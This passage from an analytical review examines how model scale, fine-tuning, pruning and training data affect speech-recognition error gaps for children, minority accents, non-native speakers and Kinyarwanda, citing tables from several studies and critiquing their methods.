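Ying and colleagues found more direct evidence of a bias towards adults. They trained small recognisers on children's speech using three kinds of input. One was the plain energy in each frequency band. The others were vectors from WavLM, an encoder already trained on 94,000 hours of mainly adult English, and from XEUS, an encoder trained on over a million hours of speech in more than 4,000 languages. For children aged 4–7, error was 10.5% with the plain input, 32.0% with WavLM and 23.4% with XEUS. For children aged 8–10, the three error rates were within one percentage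 point of each other.

What an encoder learns from adult speech can therefore hurt recognition of the youngest children, although WavLM lowered error on CMU Kids and spontaneous OGI Kids in the same study. The experiment changed the model's input rather than its size, so it supports the explanation that adult speech causes the plateau but doesn't establish it.

Dong and colleagues make a similar argument from their two Parakeet-TDT models, which have 0.6 and 1.1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the same children's recordings, the models differed by only 0.11 points, which they take as a sign of a "data ceiling" rather than a lack of capacity. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that more parameters add little when the amount of children's speech stays the same.

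Phi-4's results suggest that it had unused capacity. Zheng and colleagues gave the model each test recording along with a few transcribed recordings of other children, chosen for similar wording and sound. Its best error rate fell from 12.8% to 10.2% on MyST and from 16.2% to 7.6% on OGI Kids, with no change to its parameters. The OGI drop is less impressive than it looks because many of those recordings use the same short list of prompts, so an example could contain the exact words to be transcribed.

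Attia and colleagues point to Whisper's decoder, which learned to predict words mostly from adult speech. Children change topic abruptly and use unusual grammar. In one MyST recording, Whisper left out a word that a child said before restarting a phrase about a "grape tastic thing". *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) describes recognisers that similarly correct reduced word forms and add or drop words to suit their language model. A larger decoder might make such changes more often, which would cancel some of the benefit of recognising the sounds more accurately.

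Comparisons between model designs give this explanation mixed support. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Wav2Vec2-base, a much smaller CTC model with no such decoder, beat Whisper-large-v3 by nine points. But of the two largest Parakeet models, which have the same number of parameters, the CTC version did worse. Its error rate was 17.8%, against 13.9% for the TDT version, which uses the preceding text to predict the next token. Context from earlier words can evidently help with children's speech, at least on MyST, where most recordings are long enough to provide some. Relying heavily on expected wording is more likely to cause errors on isolated words and the broken phrases of very young children.

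## Checking minority accents and dialects

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the White speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points and a ratio of 1.8. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong, making the transcripts too poor to use, in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the White speakers'.

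Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret* reports that the interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and those with White speakers from Voices of California. Because these are separate projects, recording conditions may explain part of the gap. Differences in wording can't explain much of it, because the gap was just as large on identical phrases spoken by both groups. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attributed the gap to the part of each recogniser that processes sound and recommended more diverse training data.

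Error rates have fallen a great deal since then. Whisper large-v2 gets about 16% of words wrong on interviews from CORAAL, a lower error rate than the 2020 systems had for White speakers. The ratio of error rates between groups has improved much less. Larger models have somewhat lowered the ratio between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups, but in Whisper the ratio between non-native and native English speakers has risen with model size.

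### Several sizes of the same recogniser

Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper, Qwen3-ASR and Granite Speech in two or three sizes each. They compared ethnic groups on Fair-Speech and accents on Common Voice, where volunteers report their own accent. The table gives the error ratio for each.

| Model | Parameters | Ethnicity ratio | Accent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 244 million | 4.04 | 3.23 |
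| Whisper medium | 764 million | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 3.13 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 3.68 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.03 | 1.82 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | 2 billion | 2.53 | 3.30 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 8 billion | 2.28 | 3.74 |

The ethnicity column is the best evidence that larger models help. The ratio and the error rate for Black speakers both fell in all three families. The error rate fell from 18.6% to 10.2% in Whisper, from 11.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3 and from 13.4% to 12.1% in Granite. The absolute gap also shrank, for example from 14 points to 7 in Whisper.

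Progress towards parity was slow, however. If the ratio kept falling at the same rate with each doubling of size, Qwen3 would need to be about 400 times larger to reach parity, Whisper about 3,000 times larger and Granite about 60,000 times larger. Each of these figures is based on only two or three models, so they are very rough estimates.

The trend also depends on which groups one compares. In Granite, the ratio of Black speakers' error to White speakers' error rose from 1.3 to 1.6, because error fell by 24% for White speakers but only 10% for Black speakers. In Whisper, the same ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.1. Ginjala and colleagues interpret this as a real narrowing, but that is doubtful because it conflicts with Veliche and colleagues' measurements.

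The accent ratios are less reliable because some of the groups are tiny. The test has 1,193 recordings of American accents and 511 of Indian accents, but only 99 of Canadian, 98 of Australian and 51 of African accents. The best-served group was always the Canadians or the Australians, so a few errors in under 100 recordings can change the ratio a lot. Comparing the two largest groups gives a steadier picture:

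| Model | Indian accent (%) | American accent (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 17.6 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2 | 8.8 | 1.50 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.1 | 7.5 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8 | 5.8 | 1.35 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | 10.4 | 8.3 | 1.24 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1.21 |

Qwen3 improved modestly by this measure. Granite's ratio barely changed, although the larger Granite model did worse on both accents. Whisper large-v3 is the only clear exception to the pattern.

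### Whisper and Indian-accented speech

Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate on Indian accents than Whisper small, which has a sixth as many parameters. The increase came entirely from inserted words:

| Model | Substituted (%) | Inserted (%) | Total error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 12.92 | 3.22 | 17.6 |
| Whisper medium | 9.99 | 1.53 | 13.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.32 | 9.62 | 19.0 |

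Large-v3 substituted fewer words than either smaller model, so it was better at recognising the words people said, but it also inserted 495 extra words. Ginjala and colleagues classed 43% of these as repetition loops, in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase, and 48% as function words such as "the" and "of". The remaining 9% were invented content, as when one speaker's "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

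They describe this as a fault that Indian accents trigger, since large-v3 inserted under 1% extra words for American and Canadian speakers. The published numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that nearly all the insertions came from one recording. One example is a ten-word sentence about a man called Boyd, which large-v3 transcribed as "the 1st day of" over and over. The test allowed Whisper up to 440 tokens per recording, and common words are usually one token each. A loop that ran to the limit would therefore insert about 430 words, leaving about 65 insertions for the other 510 recordings, slightly fewer than Whisper medium's 79. Half the words in the loop are function words, which would also explain why the insertions split almost evenly between loops and function words.

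The confidence interval is consistent with this. It runs from 9.5% to 43.5% for large-v3, compared with 11.8% to 14.6% for medium. An interval that wide is typical when one extreme recording appears several times in some random resamples and not at all in others. Without those 430 words, large-v3's error on Indian accents would be about 10.6%, which is lower than medium's and about 1.4 times large-v3's error on American accents.

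A loop is still a serious failure for the person whose sentence becomes 400 words of nonsense, but one loop in 511 recordings is no evidence that Indian accents cause loops more often than other accents do. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence lasting 75% of each recording's length, large-v3's error fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on accents from England. Nearly all of that rise came from words the model added, and two or three long loops would be enough to cause it.

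Their most extreme result has the same weakness. With a shorter silence, Whisper small's accent ratio rose from 3.2 to 15.0 because its error on African accents more than quadrupled. The 51 African-accented recordings contain only about 520 words in total, so a single loop could account for the whole increase. Most of the effect disappeared with longer silences.

Even a well-established rise at large-v3 would not show that size caused it. OpenAI trained large-v3 on more speech than the smaller models, and its input has 128 frequency bands instead of 80. Testing large-v2 would have isolated size better, since its training data and input match those of the smaller models more closely. Anyone testing for accent-triggered hallucination should also report how many recordings contain a loop, because one long loop and many short ones can produce the same average insertion rate.

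### Language models and audio compression

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether a decoder trained on mostly standard written English makes disparities worse. They found no sign of this between ethnic groups. The five recognisers built on language models had ethnicity ratios of 2.28 to 3.68, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 for the three Whisper models. But the test speech consists of short commands to a phone, so it may contain little of the grammar that a language model would tend to correct.

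They conclude that the design of the audio encoder matters more for fairness than the size of the language model. They argue that compressing the encoder's output before it reaches the language model may lose fine details of pronunciation, and that recognising unfamiliar accents may depend most on those details. Among models of about 2 billion parameters, the accent ratio rose with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (low compression) to 2.00 for Canary-Qwen (medium) and 3.30 for the smaller Granite (high). The two Granite models share one encoder, and the larger, at four times the total size, had a higher accent ratio.

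This ranking depends heavily on the small groups. Qwen3, the model with the least compression, has the highest ratio between Indian and American accents, at 1.35, compared with 1.24 for Granite and 1.23 for Canary-Qwen. Granite also does better than Qwen3 between ethnic groups. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is confounded because the three models come from different developers and differ in training data. Within Qwen3, where compression is low at both sizes, the larger model had a much lower accent ratio than the smaller one.

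The case is stronger for hallucination on damaged audio. After blanking out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, they counted the inserted words and the share that came from loops:

| Model | Compression | Inserted words | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B and 8B | High | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% |

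These counts are too large for a few recordings to explain the differences. Compression may well be the reason, though the developers' training data could be another. Model size had no consistent effect on insertions. The larger Granite inserted more words than the smaller one, but Whisper large-v3 inserted fewer than Whisper small (10,365 compared with 51,797).

A low ratio between accents' error rates on clean recordings may rise with noise. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% on American ones. The ratio of Indian-accent to American-accent error rose from 1.35 to about 1.5, slightly above the smaller Qwen3's ratio on clean audio.

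### Non-native speakers

Whisper's behaviour on non-native English is a much clearer case of a ratio that rises with size. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on over 300 varieties of English. One of their seven collections, the Speech Accent Archive, has native and non-native speakers read the same paragraph, which keeps the vocabulary constant. These are the Whisper results on it, with the gaps and ratios calculated from them:

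| Whisper model | Native (%) | Non-native (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| base | 2.5 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| small | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| medium | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| large | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Larger models greatly reduced error for non-native speakers and cut the absolute gap with native speakers by more than half. But error fell proportionally faster for native speakers, so the ratio of non-native to native error rose at every step. From tiny to large, the scaling exponent was about 0.38 for native speakers and 0.28 for non-native speakers. The last two increases in the ratio are within rounding error because native speakers' error was already close to 1%.

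Roll and Graham report a larger increase when they combine collections. Non-native speakers' error was 3.4 times native speakers' error with Whisper tiny and 6.0 times with medium. This comparison is less fair because some of the non-native recordings come from language exams and an online practice platform, and no native speakers did the same tasks. Learners in an exam hesitate and make grammatical mistakes, which can raise error whatever their accent.

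Their other models don't follow such a regular pattern. On the same paragraph, the ratio was about 4 for Nvidia's 182-million-parameter Canary, 2 for the 883-million version and 5 for the 1-billion version. The 883-million version had the lowest ratio only because it did unusually badly on native speakers. Its error for non-native speakers was 4.0%, the same as the 1-billion version's.

Error also differs greatly among non-native speakers. With the largest Canary, it averaged about 10% for people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress patterns more like those of English. Roll and Graham suspect that the rhythm and pitch of a tonal language carry over into English. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) found no strong evidence of a link between error and the distance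 of a speaker's first language from English. It did find that larger models lower the average error across non-native accents, which agrees with the Whisper results.

### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

People usually replace an old recogniser with a new one, perhaps from another company, rather than choose between two sizes of one model. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether such upgrades have narrowed the gap between standard and minority accents of English. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual ASR, on eight datasets that none of the developers had used for testing. In each dataset they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent with the highest average error.

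The average gap over the whole period was large in every dataset, ranging from 9 points for Irish compared with southern British English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented compared with American readings from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which contains British and Irish accents, the gap narrowed for most of the period, then widened back to its average with the latest releases.

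The gap did not decline significantly in the other six datasets, but this is weak evidence that nothing improved. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to reach about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. The results do rule out an improvement steady enough for users to count on with each new release.

Metzger and colleagues also took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one and averaged the increase in error for each accent.

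| Dataset | Minority accent | Average increase, minority accent (points) | Average increase, standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
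| Short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The increase in error was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and significantly larger in six. The worst case was speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, whose error on the second list of short sentences rose by 65 points between Whisper large-v2 and Meta's MMS, released five months later.

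A likely reason is that developers test for some setbacks and not others. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English datasets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 accounted for accent diversity. None of the 12 were in the reports for MMS or Omnilingual. Developers will notice before release if a new model does worse on standard American English, but a setback on Nkore-accented English may go unnoticed until someone outside the company tests for it.

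However, part of the difference in the table comes from the accents' different starting error rates. If a new system makes 30% more errors for every accent, an accent with a 40% error rate gets 12 points worse, while one with a 5% error rate gets only 1.5 points worse. Dividing each accent's increase by its earlier error rate would show whether errors rise proportionally more for minority accents.

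The choice of accents also exaggerates the gaps. After seeing the results, Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the highest average error from as many as 22 in a dataset. Some groups have very few speakers. L2-Arctic has four for each first language, and the American speaker in its spontaneous part is one of the researchers, who recorded a single sample. Focusing on the worst-served accent is reasonable for judging harm, but the gap for a typical minority accent would be smaller.

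A newer model is not always larger. The 65-point setback came from moving from Whisper large-v2, which has 1.55 billion parameters, to MMS, which has 1 billion. Meta built MMS to cover many languages, not to be the best at English, and it often spells out sounds instead of writing known words. For example, it transcribed one Korean speaker's "Please call Stella" as "please costella". Canary-Qwen is a more relevant case for someone buying the next larger model. It has 2.5 billion parameters and was a leader on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but its error on Nkore-accented readings from *The Little Prince* was 10 points higher than that of the older and smaller Whisper large-v2.

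### Omitting "is" and "are"

A recogniser may make fewer errors on a dialect's pronunciation than on its grammar, or the reverse. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured two features of the dialect separately. One is omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The other is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". They used 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 people in CORAAL, the collection that supplied the Black speakers' interviews in 2020.

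To estimate the effect of omitting "is" or "are", the researchers compared 1,131 utterances without the verb with 1,575 that include it. They used a regression to account for age, gender and other differences between speakers. They tested five recognisers, including two wav2vec 2.0 models of different sizes trained on the same data, and two Kaldi systems (an older design with separate acoustic and language models) that differ mainly in hours of training speech.

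| System | Size or training speech | Overall error (%) | Added by omitted "is" or "are" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi S | 250 hours | 56.4 | 9.7 |
| Kaldi L | 2,500 hours | 55.3 | 13.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 million parameters | 47.9 | 11.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million parameters | 42.1 | 13.0 |
| Whisper tiny.en | 39 million parameters | 28.5 | 11.7 |

The omission raised error by 9.7 to 13.6 points in every system. The larger wav2vec model made fewer errors overall, but the omission raised its error slightly more than the smaller model's. Training Kaldi on ten times as much speech didn't reduce the increase either. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether the differences between sizes were significant, and the confidence intervals for the two wav2vec models overlap, so it is safe to conclude only that there is no sign of the effect shrinking.

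Dropped consonants mattered much less for the transcript as a whole, adding at most about 3 points to an utterance's error, although in all five systems they made the affected word less likely to be transcribed exactly right. Some of those errors are spelling differences. The wav2vec models often wrote "tes" when a speaker said "tes", and this was scored as an error because CORAAL uses standard spelling even when the pronunciation differs. When both features occurred in one utterance, their combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

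The estimate for the omitted verb is less certain than its consistency suggests. In a second set of utterances, which also contained consonant clusters, the omission added only 3.0 to 9.0 points. CORAAL's recordings date from 1966 to 2019, and the analysis did not adjust for which part of the collection an utterance came from. If speakers in older, lower-quality recordings omit the verb more often, some of the measured effect is due to recording quality.

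When a speaker leaves out a word, the error rate can also rise without any new mistake. Two errors in a six-word sentence give an error rate of 33%. If the speaker omits a word that the recogniser would have got right, the same two errors in five words give 40%. CORAAL utterances are short, so this could account for a substantial part of the effect. If the recogniser adds the missing "is", that counts as another error, though some users might prefer the result. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. Doing so would help to separate these causes.

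All five systems are small or old by the standards of 2026. The largest neural model has 317 million parameters, Whisper appears only in its smallest size, and none uses a large language model. A language model might handle the omission better if it had learned the dialect's grammar, or worse if it had learned to expect standard sentences. The second seems more likely because the dialect is scarce in training text. Mojarad and Tang cite a study by Deas and colleagues, which found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open collections and found that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. The Fair-Speech results can't show which effect is stronger, because they are grouped by speakers' ethnicity and not by the grammar they used.

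### Shrinking a model

Companies often make a large recogniser cheaper to run by pruning it, which means removing some of its parts. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, measured what this does to different groups. They connected a Whisper encoder to a language model with 3 billion parameters, removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and retrained the projector between the two parts after each cut. These are the Fair-Speech results for the encoder of Whisper large-v2, which starts with 32 layers:

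| Layers removed | All speakers (%) | Black speakers (%) | Asian speakers (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers slightly lowered the average error but raised error for Black speakers, already the worst-served group, by 0.9 points. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this and released the smaller model. With eight layers removed, the recogniser got about half of Black speakers' words wrong, and the absolute gap in error nearly doubled. The ratio fell slightly because error also nearly doubled for Asian speakers.

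The small rise after the first cut is the least certain part of this result. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and retraining the same version could easily shift error by half a point or more. Their significance test also resampled individual recordings instead of speakers. The later increases are far too large for either problem to explain.

The study also contains a useful test of larger encoders. Kolluri and colleagues built the same system with three unpruned Whisper encoders, keeping the language model and the training speech constant:

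| Encoder | Layers | Black speakers (%) | Asian speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 12 | 36.3 | 17.9 | 2.03 |
| Whisper medium | 24 | 27.0 | 12.5 | 2.16 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 32 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 1.99 |

Going from small to medium cut error by about a quarter for Black speakers and slightly more for Asian speakers, but going from medium to large helped neither group. The ratio between the two groups' error rates stayed near 2 throughout, whereas it fell from 4.0 to 3.1 when Ginjala and colleagues tested complete Whisper models. The difference may come from Whisper's own decoder, which the pruning study replaced, or from large-v3's additional training speech. The pruning study's system was also far less accurate, averaging 21.6% error compared with 7.8% for Whisper large-v3, probably because its projector had trained on only 100 hours of read sentences.

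Further training improved the pruned models but did not make them fairer. Kolluri and colleagues added a small set of parameters to the language model and trained them on the same general speech, without trying to favour any group. In the unpruned large-v2 system, this cut error by 19% for Asian speakers but only 10% for Black speakers, which raised the error ratio from 1.99 to 2.20. The extra training also raised the ratio at every level of pruning.

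The pattern was milder for accents on Common Voice. Removing eight layers raised the error rate from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents and from 11.1% to 17.8% for American ones. The absolute gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio of the two error rates stayed at about 1.4. In Dutch, the error rate for speakers from Belgium was 1.1 to 1.3 times that for speakers from the Netherlands, regardless of the encoder or the number of layers removed.

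## Choosing between a larger model and speech from the group itself

Someone who wants a recogniser to work better for a particular group can switch to a larger model or fine-tune a model on speech from that group. Fine-tuning has usually cut error by more, and a small fine-tuned model has often beaten a large untuned one. The table compares Whisper models on three sets of recordings, using results from Attia and colleagues for American pupils, Lathouwers and colleagues for Dutch children, and *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* for accented speech.

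| Speakers | Fine-tuned model | Error (%) | Untuned model | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pupils, conversation | small, 244 million | 9.1 | large-v2, 1.55 billion | 12.8 |
| Dutch children, mostly reading sentences | small, 244 million | 8.9 | large-v2, 1.55 billion | 16.9 |
| English speakers with 26 accents, conversation | tiny, 39 million | 48.9 | large, 1.55 billion | 58.3 |

In each row, the fine-tuning speech and the test speech came from the same collection, which favours the fine-tuned model. Lathouwers and colleagues also tested their models on noisy recordings from another collection. Fine-tuning on about eight hours of quiet Dutch speech had made the small model excellent at transcribing such speech, but it was almost useless on the noisy recordings. Its error rate there was 75.6%, barely better than the untuned large model's 77.6%.

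### The Pasketti challenge

The largest test of fine-tuning on children's speech is On Top of Pasketti, a DrivenData competition that ended in April 2026. DrivenData gathered about 515 hours of English-speaking children reading, answering prompts and talking freely, and annotators transcribed the 560,000 recordings by hand. In the main track, competitors had to transcribe the words each child meant to say, ignoring hesitations and mispronunciations.

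The winning entry in the competition had a word error rate of 19.4%, and the next two were within half a percentage point of it. Flasterstein and colleagues report that all three error rates were more than 50% lower than those of both Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on children's speech. All three entries used a fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Training the best solutions took one or two days on one to four graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $50 to $250. That estimate excludes recording and transcribing the speech, which must have cost far more.

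DrivenData then retrained the winning approaches on more data and released two models, one that predicts words and one that predicts phonetic symbols for speech sounds. The phonetic model is measured by phone error rate, which counts wrong sounds just as word error rate counts wrong words. DrivenData compares the phonetic model with PhoneticXeus, a leading open model for the same task.

| Age | Released word model (%) | Released sound model (%) | PhoneticXeus (%) |
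|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31 | 36 | 66 |
| 5–7 | 11 | 32 | 52 |
| 8–11 | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| 12 and over | 5 | 16 | 42 |

These word error rates aren't comparable with the winner's 19.4%, because the model was retrained and the test set was different. The 5% for the oldest group is also hard to interpret, because many of that group's recordings are of individual speech sounds. Untuned Whisper handles these badly, and a model can do well on them by learning the format of the exercise.

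Error on speech sounds is much lower than PhoneticXeus's at every age, but the reduction is larger for the two older groups (52% and 62%) than for the two younger ones (45% and 38%). The absolute gap between the youngest and oldest children is 20 points, compared with 24 for PhoneticXeus, but the youngest children's error is now 2.3 times the oldest children's, compared with 1.6 times for PhoneticXeus. Training on speech from a group can widen the relative gap within that group, just as using a larger model can.

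### Fine-tuning or a better base model

The headline figure of "more than 50%" overstates what fine-tuning achieved, because the winners also started from a newer and better model than Whisper. The winner, Kotaro Watanabe, published enough intermediate results to separate the two effects roughly. His write-up in *Now that we are done, who wants to talk about what worked?*, a thread on DrivenData's forum, begins with the 0.6-billion-parameter Parakeet. These are word error rates on the competition's public test:

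| Model | All recordings (%) | Noisy classrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet v3, untuned | 32.0 | 56.8 |
| Parakeet v3, fine-tuned | 23.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, fine-tuned on strictly filtered speech | 22.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, fine-tuned on more speech | 19.8 | 49.7 |
| Average of several fine-tuned Qwen3 models | 18.9 | 48.4 |

Error fell by 13.2 points in all. Fine-tuning Parakeet accounts for 8.6 of them, or about two thirds. Moving to Qwen3, a system about three times as large, accounts for 3.7 points, and averaging several models for 0.9. Watanabe never reported an error rate for untuned Qwen3, so this division depends on the order he made the changes in. If untuned Qwen3 was already much better than Parakeet on these children's speech, the change of base model accounts for more than 3.7 points.

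The pattern reverses in noisy classrooms, where fine-tuning Parakeet contributed almost nothing. Watanabe concluded that the difference lay in the model, so he switched to Qwen3, but his first Qwen3 run did no better than Parakeet in noise. He had trained it only on recordings that a Parakeet model could transcribe with under 15% error, which probably excluded most of the noisy ones. Error in classrooms dropped after he relaxed this filter. The improvement most likely required both a stronger model and the difficult recordings.

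Artificial noise was a poor substitute for those recordings. Watanabe found that mixing noise into clean speech didn't help, although Flasterstein and colleagues say such alterations gave other entries their final advantage.

### What fine-tuning does to other speakers

Attia and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on children's speech in 2023 and tested it on four kinds of recording, so their study gives the clearest record of the side effects of fine-tuning. They used about 130 hours of MyST, a set of American science-tutoring conversations, and in some runs added 35 hours of the scripted part of CSLU Kids. They also tested on the spontaneous part of CSLU Kids and on adult audiobooks, but did not train any model on either. The table covers the English-only models.

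| Model | Fine-tuning speech | MyST (%) | CSLU scripted (%) | CSLU spontaneous (%) | Adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | none | 13.9 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| small | MyST | 9.1 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 4.2 |
| small | MyST and CSLU scripted | 9.2 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 4.7 |
| medium | none | 13.2 | 18.6 | 31.9 | 3.0 |
| medium | MyST | 8.9 | 47.9 | 25.6 | 4.0 |
| medium | MyST and CSLU scripted | 8.9 | 2.4 | 16.5 | 3.5 |

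Fine-tuning the small model on MyST removed 35% of its errors there. Moving from small to medium without fine-tuning removed 5%.

But a model fine-tuned on one set of children got much worse on another. After training on MyST alone, the medium model's error on scripted CSLU speech rose from 18.6% to 47.9%. Attia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context in those recordings, many of which are single words. Adding scripted speech to the training data lowered the error to 2.4%. That figure is too optimistic, because the children all read from the same 319 prompts and the researchers split the recordings at random. The test therefore repeated prompts from training, and probably voices too.

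Recognition of adult speech also got slightly worse. Attia and colleagues describe the loss as only about one percentage point, but the small model trained on both collections made 55% more errors on adult speech. In the medium model trained on both, the ratio of MyST error to adult error fell from 4.4 to 2.5, partly because the model recognised adults less well. The narrower gap between children and adults therefore overstates the improvement for children.

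The Learning Agency, an education research organisation, reports in *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* that fine-tuning reduced error by 20% in one study and by an average of 70% in another. Attia and colleagues found a wider range within a single study, from an 87% reduction to a 158% increase, depending on how closely the training speech matched the test speech.

### Repeating the youngest children's recordings

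Sometimes the group's speech is already in the training data but makes up too little of it. Ying and colleagues trained a small recogniser from scratch on MyST, CMU Kids and OGI Kids. They then trained it again with four copies of every recording of a child aged 4–7 and two copies of every recording of a child aged 11–15.

| Training data | Ages 4–7 (%) | Ages 8–10 (%) | Ages 11–15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
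| Each recording once | 10.5 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Younger and older children repeated | 7.8 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

Error for the youngest children fell by 26% when existing recordings were repeated in training, with no new recordings added. This brought it below the 9.0% error of a 1-billion-parameter model that Ying and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same collections, though the larger model still did better on the other two age groups. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, because the repeats made the training set 61% larger and the middle group improved slightly without any repeats.

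This is consistent with Zolkepli's finding that repeated clips help less than new ones, because new recordings add voices and words, while repetition only gives a group more weight in training. Repeating clips costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to try it before collecting more speech.

### Fifty hours of Kinyarwanda

In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurements of how much an hour of training speech reduces recognition error for low-resource languages. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, and tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings.

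| Hours of Kinyarwanda | Word error (%) | Character error (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 | 25.4 | – |
| 1 | 47.6 | 17.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| about 1,400 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 20.9 |

Fine-tuning on one hour of speech raised word error but cut character error by a third. The model was evidently getting more letters right, but not yet more whole words. Someone who looked only at word error would have given up on fine-tuning just before it started to work.

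The first 50 hours removed 72% of the errors. Nobody knows where within those 50 hours most of the improvement happened, because Akera and colleagues tested nothing between 1 and 50. Beyond that point the results follow a power law closely:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(12.51/7.14)}{\ln(1{,}400/50)}=\frac{0.561}{3.332}\approx 0.17$$

Each doubling of the hours therefore removed about 11% of the errors. The error rate showed no sign of levelling off by 1,400 hours, but at that rate of improvement, halving the final 7.1% would take about 60 times as much speech, or more than 80,000 hours.

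In the low-resource languages in OWLS, each doubling of parameters removed about 8% of the errors. At that rate, reducing error from 44.4% to 12.5% would take a model about 30,000 times larger. This estimate is rough and could easily be off by a large factor, because the OWLS rate comes from other languages and another family of models. Even so, no realistic increase in size would match the first 50 hours of speech. After that, doubling the model's size and doubling the data have similar effects, so the choice depends on which costs less.

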